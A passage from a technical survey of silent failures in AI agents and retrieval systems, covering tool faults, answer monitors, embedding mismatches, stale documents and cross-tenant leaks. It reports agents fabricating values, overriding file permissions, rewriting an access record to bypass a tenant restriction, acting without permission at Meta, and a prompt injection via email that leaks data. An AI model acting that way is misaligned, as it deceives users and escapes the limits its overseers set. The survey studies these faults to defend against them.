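- Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report missing data and never invent values. Fabrication after denied permission fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%.
- Kraishan told two models to check every tool result. They flagged 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without the instruction.

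These instructions seem to help when the fault is visible in the result and the model only has to be told that it may report it, but they do little when the model has to work out that a normal-looking value is wrong. Sethi and colleagues tested only unusable tool results, so their test does not show how often the model would write "FAILED" about a usable one.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that warned of tool failures and described ways to recover. On tasks in its ToolMaze benchmark where a tool returned a wrong value once and then worked normally, the prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 6.75% to 43.25%. But some of ToolMaze's wrong values are absurd, such as a negative stock count, and the researchers used the prompt only in runs with a fault, so its drawbacks in normal use are unknown.

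A warning about a particular result may need to suggest alternatives. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attached a notice to suspicious tool results in ToolMaze, naming the problem and listing other tools the agent could use. The notice raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, a notice without the list did no better than no notice. Dip and colleagues found that a warning reduced wrong answers only from 74.0% to 70.1%, whereas having the harness withhold the result reduced them to 1.7%.

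### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tried to catch fabricated answers before they reached the user. An early version of their monitor asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, but the model had no way to verify correctness. Of the model's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 to correct ones.

Their second version checks as much as possible with ordinary code:

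1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. **Restating.** If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again and checks the new answer.
3. **Recomputing.** For a sum, average or count, code recalculates the figure from the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the two differ. This happens before any grounding objection, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
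4. **Drift check.** A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

An objection prompts the agent to revise its answer once but does not block it, so a false alarm need not ruin a correct answer. Sonnet also reviews each step after the first visible error and can send the agent advice up to five times. This supervision accounts for most of the overhead, averaging 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps.

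With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the drift check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Sonnet is a stronger model than any of the four agents, so some of the extra correct answers may come from its advice during the run rather than from the final checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 benefited least. Its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its share of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

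The monitor is weakest on partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs. The revenue example shows why, since code that recomputes the total from the rows the agent received also gets 32,000. To catch the mistake, the monitor would need a fact from outside the result, such as the number of rows in the full table.

### Whether stronger models help

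In RetryRealistic, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in 18.9% of runs and fabricated in 25.9%, while DeepSeek-V4 answered correctly in 67.6% and fabricated in 5.5%. Reasoning seems to explain part of this gap. When Kaynar and colleagues made the agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication across all four agents rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted less false content, and that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted less than the non-reasoning versions.

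More capable agents are also better at getting around a visible fault. When the researchers let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek's success rate after a denial rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B reached 4.2%. That is a good result in a test, but a company may not want agents to override their own access limits.

But a model that completes more tasks is not always less likely to fabricate when it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct 62.9% of the time, almost as often as DeepSeek, but fabricated in 19.0% of runs, slightly more often than Llama 3.1 70B. DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

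Zhu and colleagues compared six open-weight models of different sizes. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in success on fault-free tasks, but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. Six models from several developers are weak evidence for a trend. Extra thinking time did not help on this benchmark either. When Panthi and Abdelfattah gave two DeepSeek models a thinking budget of 8,192 tokens, the models completed 27 of 160 runs without the notices, the same number as before.

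Kraishan found that reasoning models flagged faults less often than the ordinary versions, by 9.3 points, and recovered no more often. The studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this seems to contradict the RetryRealistic result. Kaynar and colleagues tested the same agents with and without written reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared reasoning and ordinary versions of three models, and only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference. Kraishan's judge also read only the agent's response after the call. It would therefore count a fault as missed if a model identified it in its private reasoning but left it out of its response, as the Qwen models did in tests by Yang and colleagues.

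Stronger models fabricate less on balance, but they improve more on visible errors than on plausible wrong data. Yang and colleagues also ran their search test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the false answer about half the time. Even when they had answered correctly without the tool, they adopted the false answer in 33% to 40% of cases. Stronger models may get better at questioning an odd value or an old date. Missing rows are harder to detect, because a model that doesn't know how long the table should be has to think of running a second query to count the rows.

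## Retrieval that returns the wrong documents without an error

Embedding search, a common way to find documents for a language model, ranks the passages in the index by how closely they match the question and returns the best few, even if none of them is relevant. It therefore almost never returns an empty list, as a database filter does when nothing matches.

### How embedding search ranks passages

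An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Before any user asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages, encodes each one and stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the same model encodes it, and the search software compares the question q with each passage d by cosine similarity:

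cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The software sorts the passages by similarity and returns the top k, where the developer sets k.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose a customer asks whether they can return headphones after 40 days. Embedding model A encodes the question as (0.8, 0.6), and the return policy's vector is (0.6, 0.8). All the vectors here have length 1, so the similarity is the dot product, 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96.

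| Passage | Vector from model A | Similarity to the question | Vector from model B | Similarity to the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return policy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.28 |
| Delivery times | (1, 0) | 0.80 | (0, −1) | −0.60 |
| Gift card terms | (0, 1) | 0.60 | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Staff parking | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 |

With k = 2 and model A throughout, the search returns the return policy and the delivery times. If someone deletes the return policy, the search returns the delivery times and the gift card terms.

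The last two columns show what happens when somebody rebuilds the index with model B but still sends questions through model A. Model B is just as good as model A, because it only rotates every vector a quarter circle clockwise, and the similarities would stay the same if the question also went through model B. But the question from model A now matches staff parking perfectly, and the return policy drops to third place.

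Nothing in this process causes an error. The software multiplies and sorts as many numbers as before, takes the same time and returns two passages with a success code.

### When the question and the index use different models

Paul and Nandy (2026) describe 150 real incidents in *Compound AI System Reliability*. In one, a company's scheduled job re-encoded the index with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, while questions were still encoded with the older text-embedding-ada-002. Both models produce 1,536 numbers per text by default, so the database had no size mismatch to reject. Mean cosine similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The search kept returning k passages, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. The search software computed the similarities throughout, but apparently nobody had set an alarm on them.

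In another of their examples, an index rebuild changed how the system normalised its vectors (scaled them to a standard length). About 40% of the retrieved passages were irrelevant, and nobody noticed for eleven days that answer quality had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Paul and Nandy attribute the failure to a shift in cosine similarities. But rescaling a vector doesn't change its cosine similarity, so the system was probably ranking by dot product, which depends on length.

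The damage from a mismatch depends on the pair of models. A passage has a similarity of 1 with itself if the same model encodes it twice. *IVF-TQ* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.51 when two closely related models encoded the same passages, and 0.24 for two less closely related models.

In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) ran queries from a new model against an old text index and got 59% to 72% of the results that a full rebuild would have given. The two models' vectors differ in size, so a live database would have rejected those queries, and the test must have converted them somehow. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried a different pair of models and first fitted a rotation to align their vectors. The search still reached only 46.8% of the new model's recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds. A proper upgrade would have raised recall from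 0.83 to 0.88, so a careless one can lose far more than the new model gains.

The standard procedure is to build a second index with the new model, check it, and then switch to the new model for questions and the new index for search at the same time. Zhao and colleagues note that this takes days of accelerator time for hundreds of millions of documents. Some teams therefore re-encode documents gradually in the background, but Vejendla warns that this can leave vectors from both models in one index. A question encoded with the new model then matches the re-encoded documents properly but the others badly. Spot checks of only the re-encoded documents would miss the problem.

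A partly rebuilt index can still work if the software keeps the old and new vectors separate. In one test, Zhao and colleagues retrieved candidates from the old index, then encoded and re-scored them with the new model. They re-encoded only 26.4% of the collection, and recall was within 0.0023 of the new model's.

### Old versions that match as well as current ones

An index can also work correctly but contain the wrong text. The shop's index still held the 60-day return policy after the limit had dropped to 30 days. Rerunning the indexing job would have fixed this only if the job also removed the old copy, because similarity search cannot tell apart two versions of the same rule. Xu (2026) uses almost the same example in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noting that a question is about equally similar to the "30 days" and "60 days" versions.

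Xu built an artificial collection of 258 passages in which each policy had four versions. For questions about the current rule, ranking by similarity alone put an outdated passage first 35% of the time. Adding a score for recency cut this to 6.7%. The test used a single random seed and word-frequency vectors instead of a neural embedding model, so these rates are unlikely to hold for a real system.

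The newest version isn't always the right one either. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) gives the example of a user asking how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming platform. Ordinary search returned conflicting passages about versions 14, 15 and 16, and the user needed the one about version 15.

Sometimes the newer document is a poor match for the question. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), an engineer asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a JavaScript library, is still unpatched. The original report uses the same words as the question, but the note announcing the fix describes a "release" and ranked 420th of 2,300 documents. The model never received the note and answered that the flaw was unpatched. Sorting the retrieved passages by date would not have helped, because the note was not among them.

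Models often answer incorrectly when given an outdated document, even if they answer correctly without it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where the official answer had changed. It counts only questions that a model answered correctly without any document. A single outdated document overturned 30% of those answers for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

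Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document and changed only the date of the question, which changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt also gave the date on which the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. The shop could therefore mark its old policy "valid until March". But someone would have to add that label when the policy changes, and in the shop's case nobody reran the indexing job.

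### Relevant documents that the search never reaches

The lodash note was hard to find with one particular question. Some documents are hard to find with almost any question, and Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, call these blind spots. They measured them with pairs of related Wikipedia subjects, such as a church and Romanesque architecture:

1. Encode the opening paragraph about Romanesque architecture as the query.
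2. Place the paragraph about the church among 799 paragraphs on unrelated subjects.
3. Rank all 800 and check whether the church is in the top 50.
4. Repeat with the church's other related subjects. The share of successes is its retrieval probability score.

Contriever, a widely used embedding model, averaged about 0.11, compared with 0.06 for random order. This is a harsh test, since a customer's question is usually closer to its answer than a church is to an architectural style. A simple program could predict the score from the vector alone, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.78 depending on the embedding model, so a team can identify documents at risk before adding them to the index. Taghavi and colleagues added background text to such documents, which improved rankings on three benchmarks by an average of 4.5 points out of 100.

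Raising k also brings in more of the missing documents, but a longer context can make the model's answers worse.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Many evaluation tools compare the answer with the retrieved passages. A faithfulness score, also called groundedness, is the share of the answer's claims that the passages support. RAGAS, a popular tool, uses a judge model to split the answer into claims and check each one. If the shop's assistant tells a customer "you have 60 days to return an item", the answer scores 1.0 because the retrieved policy supports it.

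An incomplete answer can also score 1.0. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), a paper from JPMorgan, gives the example of a question about a central bank's announcement. The answer draws on the policy statement and the main news story. The search did not return the updated forecasts, the press conference transcript or the recorded dissents, although all three are in the index.

Faithfulness scores are better suited to cases where the passages are right and the answer departs from them. For example, a model may ignore the passages and answer from what it learned in training. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), attributes 8.1% of failures in retrieval systems to this. The problem is hard to notice while the answer from training is correct, and it causes errors once the documents change.

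Guo also ran RAGAS on 400 answers that experts had confirmed as unfaithful. With a cut-off of 0.7, it flagged 36.8% of them. That seems to mean that the tool misses almost two-thirds of violations, but there are several reasons not to apply the figure to other systems:

- A table in the same thesis gives a detection rate of 71.4% for faithfulness violations. The table draws on three tools, which may explain part of the difference.
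- Answers from the model's memory made up 38% of the misses. The table lists these as a separate type of failure, outside the scope of current metrics.
- Another 29% of the misses overstressed some retrieved facts at the expense of others. A claim-by-claim check will usually pass such an answer, because each claim has support.
- All 400 answers were violations, so the test gives no false alarm rate. The result also depends on the cut-off, the judge model and the choice of answers.

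The test is still good evidence that a high faithfulness score does not clear an answer.

An engineer also can't tell from a falling faithfulness score whether to investigate the index or the model. On 500 questions, Guo replaced the best passage with a worse one, and RAGAS faithfulness fell by 19.3 points. Using a weaker language model with the original passages lowered it by 15.9 points. Rating the passages against the question, without using the answer, separated the two causes better.

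### Searching for what the first search missed

To find a relevant document that never reached the context, something has to search again. Joshi and colleagues built an audit called Re:CAP that does this for a sample of queries:

1. Run the normal system and keep its passages and answer.
2. Have a model list the topics that they cover, and the names, numbers and dates in the question and answer.
3. Have a model write five new questions about relevant topics missing from the list. Each must include one of the names, numbers or dates, which keeps it on the subject.
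4. Run these questions through the same search engine, with the original user's access permissions, and collect up to 50 documents for each. Drop any that have already appeared.
5. Have a judge model label each remaining document as a new topic, a subtopic, redundant, irrelevant or contradictory. New topics and subtopics count as gaps and go on the list.
6. Repeat from step 3 until a round finds nothing new, with a limit of three rounds or 50 topics.

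On two public question sets with known relevant documents, 9.2% and 29.4% of the relevant documents that Re:CAP found were missing from the top 500 results of BM25, a standard keyword search. Part of this gap arose because Re:CAP used embedding search as well as keyword search. When compared with the combined top 500 results of keyword, embedding and hybrid search, the shares fell to 2.5% and 10.0%. On a set of COVID-19 research questions with hundreds of relevant papers each, 48.0% of the relevant papers that Re:CAP found were missing from the BM25 results, and 21.2% were missing from the combined results.

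Joshi and colleagues then audited 200 queries on each of two live systems. Those systems have no list of relevant documents, so three annotators read 180 documents that the judge had marked as gaps and decided that 73.9% added information the answer lacked. This shows that most reported gaps are real, but it doesn't show how many gaps the audit missed or whether users needed the extra information.

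Re:CAP is less useful as an alarm. Its gap rate, which can't exceed 1, averaged 0.99 and 0.96 on the live systems, so it had almost no room to rise if the index broke. The number of gaps per query is not much better. In tests on one public set, switching from hybrid search to weaker keyword search raised the average by 0.28, while repeated runs of an unchanged system had a standard deviation of 0.19. Recall was much steadier, and the team suggests treating a five-point drop as a real fault. But calculating recall requires a list of the relevant documents, which live systems don't have.

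The audit takes 250 to 500 model calls per query. It cost between $0.59 and $2.05 per query on the public sets, and $24.86 for one live query. Using a smaller model throughout cut costs by a factor of 4.6 and lowered recall by about half a point. Even then the audit is too expensive to run on every request, and Joshi and colleagues recommend running it on a sample before changing the index, the embedding model or the ranking.

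Re:CAP checks for missing topics, so it may not catch outdated answers. If the shop's index held both the old and current return policies and the assistant used the old one, the judge could label the current policy contradictory. Re:CAP discards documents with that label.

### Cheaper signals

Simpler checks each detect some of these faults. The table gives the result one would expect from each check.

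| Fault | Similarity scores | Document dates | Fixed test queries | Answers before and after an index update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and index use different models | Fall | Normal | Fail | Many change |
| Index holds an outdated copy | Normal | Copy is older than its source | Fail, if the expected answer is current | No update to compare |
| Old and new versions both in the index | Normal | Show the older version, if accurate | Fail, if the old version ranks first | May change when the new version arrives |
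| Search never reaches a document | Often normal | Normal | Fail, if a query covers it | May not change |

**Similarity scores** take almost no extra work to monitor, because the search already computes them. In their test system, Paul and Nandy checked that the mean similarity of the retrieved passages stayed above 0.62. A check with the same threshold would have caught the fall to 0.41 on the first day of the nine-day incident. Typical similarities differ between embedding models, so a team has to set a new threshold whenever it changes models on purpose.

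Comparing **document dates** would have exposed the shop's fault without any model, because a program could check the date of each indexed copy against the date its source last changed. Dates are less reliable for ranking, since many old documents are still correct. When Ahmed and colleagues ranked passages by both relevance and date, the share of correct answers overturned by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The improvement was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could raise the outdated document's rank.

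**Fixed test queries** are questions for which the team already knows the right document. They check the whole search path, but only for the questions on the list, and somebody has to update the expected answers when a policy changes. They should run on the live index, because Zhao and colleagues found that quality measurements from one million passages did not reliably hold for the full collection of 8.8 million.

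**Comparing answers before and after an index update** requires a correction for chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently when nothing has changed. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) ask each question twice with the old index and twice with the new one. A judge model decides which answers agree, with the source index hidden. The effect of the update is how much answers from different indexes disagree, minus how much answers from the same index disagree.

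Ning and Li compared answers to 400 questions as they expanded a web index from one part to seven. Answers from different indexes disagreed 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for answers from the same index, so the expansion added about 10 percentage points of disagreement. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, because some gains and losses cancelled out and many of the answers that changed were marked wrong both before and after. On a set of 200 trivia questions, the expansion added only 2.1 points of disagreement.

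For 40 of the 400 questions, the two old answers agreed, the two new answers agreed, and the old answers differed from the new ones. An accuracy score would have missed 35 of these changes because it marked all four answers wrong. A changed answer can also be an improvement. When asked who plays a character in the television series *Line of Duty*, the system answered "unknown" with the small index and named the right actor with the large one. A person still has to read the 40 changed answers to find the harmful ones, but doesn't have to read all 400.

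## User data that reaches the wrong person or conversation

Retrieval can also return a document that matches the question but that the user should not see. Suppose the company that built the shop's assistant serves many shops from one index. Each shop is a tenant, an organisation that shares the system with others and must not see their data. A manager asks what discount the shop gets from its courier, and the best match in the index is a rival shop's courier contract. The search succeeds, the reply arrives in the usual few seconds, and it gets a perfect faithfulness score because the contract supports every claim, even though the manager should not have access to that contract.

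Complaints exposed several of the silent failures described so far, but a complaint is less likely here. The manager may assume that the discount is their own shop's, and the rival never sees the conversation.

### A test with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured what happens when nothing checks permissions. They gave each of three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) 100 documents in a shared system, with some overlap in topics. In each configuration they ran 300 queries that users were entitled to make and 300 cross-tenant probes, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. They also ran 90 probes containing hostile instructions.

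In the gated configurations, software checked the user's permissions before the search and removed any forbidden passages afterwards. The agent's loop ran in the customer's program (the client) or on the provider's server.

| Configuration | Cross-tenant probes that leaked | Hostile probes that leaked | Median time, authorised queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client, no gate | 98–100% | 80.0% | 3.6 s |
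| Client, gated | 0% | 0% | 3.4 s |
| Server, no gate | 98–100% | 62.2% | 7.5 s |
| Server, gated | 0% | 0% | 6.4 s |

The near-total leakage is unsurprising, since embedding search returns the closest matches regardless of who is asking, and the probes asked for another tenant's documents. This result doesn't show how often ordinary questions cause leaks. In a separate test with artificial vectors that made different tenants' documents look very similar, 52% of ungated queries leaked. The zeros don't rule out a low leak rate, since a system that leaked on 1% of probes would still pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time.

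The last column shows why a latency chart can't reveal a missing permission gate. The gate adds about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly for a call to the login server. But the gated configurations had lower median times than the ungated ones, because the model's response time varied by far more than that.

The client and server versions were equally safe in this test, but a faulty or malicious client can skip the gated search and call an ungated one. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend running the loop on the server.

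### Where the user's identity gets lost

An agent often reaches a database through a service account (a login for software rather than a person) that can read every tenant's rows. This login doesn't identify which user a query is for, so the model has to include that information when it writes the tool call.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, studied this problem in hotel software, where one user may manage several hotels. Many tools in this software take a tenant number that identifies the hotel, and the server checks that the user has access to that tenant. In 41 trials that gave the model a plausible reason to look outside its current task, it requested another tenant's data 26 times. The server granted all 26 requests because the user's credential covered both tenants. The model's answer might then give one hotel's data to a guest of the other.

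The proposed remedy is to remove the tenant number from the tool's inputs and take the tenant from the user's signed login token instead, so that no tool call can request another tenant's rows. In 12 of 56 trials, however, agents got around this restriction by rewriting the record of which tenants they could access, which the test had left writable. That record therefore needs a cryptographic signature too.

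Programmers can also forget the tenant filter. A system with 20 tools and 30 tables has up to 600 places where a query needs this filter, and a query that lacks it returns other tenants' rows without an error. Baig and colleagues route every query through one piece of code that adds the filter and raises an error on any attempt to bypass it.

Some systems rely on the model to limit each query to data the user is allowed to see. In a small study in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), models wrote database queries for users who could see only certain rows, such as those for one region. DeepSeek-Coder broke these access rules in 50.3% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2.8%. Newer models may do better, but even a 2.8% rate would mean 280 violations in 10,000 queries.

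Even when all these checks work, a cache can give one user's answer to another. It stores answers for reuse, usually with the text of the question as the key. If the key doesn't also identify the user, the second person to ask "What is my balance?" gets the first person's balance. Cached replies are also faster, so the error slightly improves the response times shown on the dashboard.

In a long conversation, a passage that the system retrieved in the first turn stays in the context even if the user loses access to it before the tenth. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permissions again on every turn.

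### Filtering after the search

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares three ways to control access to documents in an index, using an insurance officer who may see one claim but not the next:

- **Filter during the search.** The index stores permissions with each passage. Every change of policy means updating the passages it affects.
- **Separate collections.** Each group's documents have their own index. This gives the strongest isolation, but storage and complexity grow with the number of groups.
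- **Filter after the search.** The search covers everything, and software removes forbidden passages before the model reads them. This is the easiest to build and the weakest, because nothing else protects the passages if that filter fails.

Filtering afterwards also loses documents that the user may see. Suppose the search fetches 25 passages, removes the forbidden ones and keeps the best five of the rest. If other tenants own all 25, the user gets nothing, even when their own index entries contain the answer. Arceo and Narsing measured recall in the top five results as the collection grew:

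| Passages in the collection | Recall when filtering after the search |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

No data leaked at any size, but at 50,000 passages the search was almost useless, which a test on a small collection would not have revealed. The model may then tell the user that no such document exists, as models did with the empty people-search results. Filtering during the search avoids the problem.

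*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) reviewed 118 studies of protections for retrieval systems. One found that filtering after the search still exposed forbidden material in 86.1% of queries, whereas Arceo and Narsing's filter let none through. The two studies probably measured exposure at different points, since a forbidden passage can leave the database without reaching the user.

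In another study covered by the review, a filter that used a model to infer permissions from language did worse than a simple filter with fixed rules. The model-based filter scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

### Rules that depend on correct labels

Moving the filter into the database protects against mistakes in application code. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, ran 1,000 queries with the filter in application code and 1,000 with it in the database. The first design leaked on 0.2% of queries and the second on none. They simulated the application bugs, so the 0.2% mostly reflects how often the simulation broke the filter.

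Their example database query also filters by tenant using a condition that a programmer could leave out. Row-level security, a feature of PostgreSQL and some other databases, avoids this risk by applying the condition automatically.

But the database can only compare a label on the document with a label on the user. If someone uploads the rival's courier contract to the wrong folder, the indexing job may label it as the manager's. The rule then permits the search to return it. Arceo and Narsing state that their guarantee of zero leakage assumes that the login system assigns every user to the right tenant and that every document has the right owner.

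Labels on users can be wrong too. While building their system, Baig and colleagues found that it treated digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, as ordinary numbers, so an administrator could fail to realise that two different-looking group names gave access to the same tenant.

There is little measured evidence on how much damage wrong labels do. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) reports that defences in hybrid RAG systems remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were randomly wrong. These systems search for a passage and then follow links to related records. A harmless passage that mentions a supplier may lead to restricted records about that supplier, which a search without links would not have reached. Wrong labels may therefore do more harm in these systems than in plain search, where the result may not apply.

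### Memory and conversations with several people

Separating tenants doesn't protect people within the same organisation from each other. A personal assistant may learn something in one conversation and use it in another. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, proposes attaching an audience to each stored fact, meaning the people present when the assistant learned it. Fact m may enter the context only if every current viewer belongs to its audience:

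viewers ⊆ audience(m)

For example, Priya's assistant takes part in a group chat with Alice and Bob, and in a private chat with Alice.

| Stored fact | Audience | Private chat with Alice | Private chat with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting moved to Friday | Priya, Alice, Bob | May use | May use |
| Alice is applying for another job | Priya, Alice | May use | Must not use |

A summary that combines both facts can be shown only to Priya and Alice, because they are the only people allowed to see both. If the system can't identify a viewer, it uses only public facts.

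Liu tested the rule on 10,000 computer-generated histories. Without the rule, 82% of contexts contained at least one forbidden fact, while none of 200,000 did with it. Correct code would guarantee that zero, so the rule's effect on useful memories is more informative. The rule raised the share of relevant, permitted facts in the top five results by 30 percentage points, because forbidden facts no longer took up places.

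Scoring the answers would have missed most of this exposure, because only seven answers given without the rule used another person's fact in place of the right one. A model that reads a secret can still give an acceptable answer, but it may reveal the secret on a later turn.

People other than the user may read an assistant's output. In *Position*, a paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) give the example of Alice using an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. The assistant can search everything Alice is allowed to read, but Bob will read the reply. They argue that the assistant's context should contain only information that all participants, including recipients, are allowed to read.

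The risk is greater when Bob is hostile. An instruction hidden in his email can cause the assistant to put Alice's confidential material in the reply, because the model reads instructions and retrieved text in the same context and can't reliably tell them apart. Bhatt and colleagues found that such attacks can succeed even when people review both the email and the draft. If the search leaves out everything Bob isn't allowed to read, the reply cannot contain it.

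In the ungated configurations that Arceo and Narsing tested, plain requests for another tenant's documents caused leaks more often than hostile probes did.

### Two requests that overwrite each other

A conversation can also lose the user's own data. The harness stores the conversation's history between model calls. Suppose a customer sends "Please replace the headphones instead of refunding me" from a laptop and, half a second later, "Use my new address, 12 Mill Road" from a phone. The harness handles both messages at the same time.

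| Time | First request (replacement) | Second request (address) | Stored history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Reads the history | | 6 turns |
| 0.5 s | Waits for the model | Reads the history | 6 turns |
| 3.0 s | Waits for the model | Saves the old turns, the address and the reply | 8 turns, with the address |
| 5.0 s | Saves the old turns, the replacement request and the reply | | 8 turns, without the address |

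The first request erased the address because it saved a history it had read before the address arrived. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which request finishes last. Both requests returned status 200, the code for success.

The customer then asks when the replacement will arrive. The model's context contains eight well-formed turns and no sign that one is missing, so the model takes the old address from the customer record and replies that the replacement will arrive there on Friday. The customer, who saw the assistant confirm the new address, will probably think the model forgot it.

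Pandey and Singh found this kind of fault in their own test software. It preserved the facts they tracked almost perfectly with five conversations running at once, but only about 28% of the time with 100. The conversations also shared one store, so a request could pick up parts of somebody else's conversation. They noticed the fault only because they were scoring how well facts survived from turn to turn. The tests used a simulated model provider, so the figures do not show how often live products lose turns.

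The fix was to give each conversation its own copy of the history before waiting for the model. This stops conversations from mixing, but two requests in the same conversation could still overwrite each other. For gateways that store histories, the recommended solution is a lock on each conversation, which makes the second request wait for the first. The customer then waits a few seconds longer, and a latency chart can show the delay. A simpler check is to count turns, because two messages and two replies should have added four turns to the history, but it grew by only two.

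### Incidents at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the agent responded without permission and an employee followed its advice. For more than two hours, this exposed large amounts of data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

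Accounts differ on how serious the exposure was. ITPro reports that it included sensitive user data, while Meta said that "no user data was mishandled". Both could be true if employees could see the data but nobody misused it. In The News' *AI gone wrong?*, a Meta spokesperson said that more checking before acting on the advice would have prevented the incident.

The agent didn't need access to the exposed data, because a person made the change. A log of the documents the agent had read might have looked normal. To catch this kind of exposure, a company has to monitor changes in who can read its data.

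In November 2026, Meta employees worried in internal posts that Muse, the company's AI agent, was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that one employee got a reminder from Muse on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

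These posts are evidence of what employees saw, but they don't establish the cause. An agent with permission to read a phone's notifications could send the same reminder without mixing up any accounts. To tell which had happened, the employee would need a record of where the agent read the message and whose permission it used.

### Comparing readers with recipients

For each passage that enters the context, the harness can log the owner, the user whose permissions allowed the read, and everyone who will receive the answer. A program can then check whether every recipient is allowed to read every passage, and raise an alarm if not.

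| Passage | Owner | Read with the permissions of | Recipient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return policy | Manager's shop | Manager | Manager | Pass |
| Courier contract | Rival shop | Service account | Manager | Alarm |
| Staff pay list | Manager's shop | Manager | Customer, by email | Alarm |

The pay list shows why the log needs to record both the reader and the recipient. The manager was allowed to read the list, so a permission check at the time of the search would have passed. If the log records only the service account for every read, an investigator can't tell which user the search was for.

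Bhatt and colleagues point out that filters that check answers for sensitive patterns, such as card numbers, don't track whether an answer draws on material its reader isn't allowed to see. A phone number has the same format whether it belongs to the reader or to a stranger.

If the comparison uses the same document labels as the database filter, a mislabelled contract passes both. A team can reduce this risk by regularly checking a sample of labels against the permissions in the system the documents came from.

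### Planted records that must never appear

A team can also put a fake record in each tenant's data, such as an invented customer with a unique name, and raise an alarm if it appears in another tenant's context. No request should return the record to another tenant, so its appearance there is strong evidence of a leak.

A fake customer record that no question matches will never appear, even if the permission filter is missing. The team therefore needs to probe for the record from other tenants, as Arceo and Narsing did. If the filter is missing altogether, a few probes will almost certainly reveal that.

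Occasional faults take many more. If a fault leaks on a share p of probes, and each probe is independent, the chance that n probes catch it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the 0.2% rate in Budigi and Sirigiri's simulation, 300 probes would have a 45% chance of catching the fault. Reaching 95% would take about 1,500 probes.

The alarm should search the context as well as the answer, because the model may rephrase what it reads. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, an output filter removed all long copied passages, but someone who asked three follow-up questions still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. An alarm that looks for exact text in answers could miss this kind of leak.

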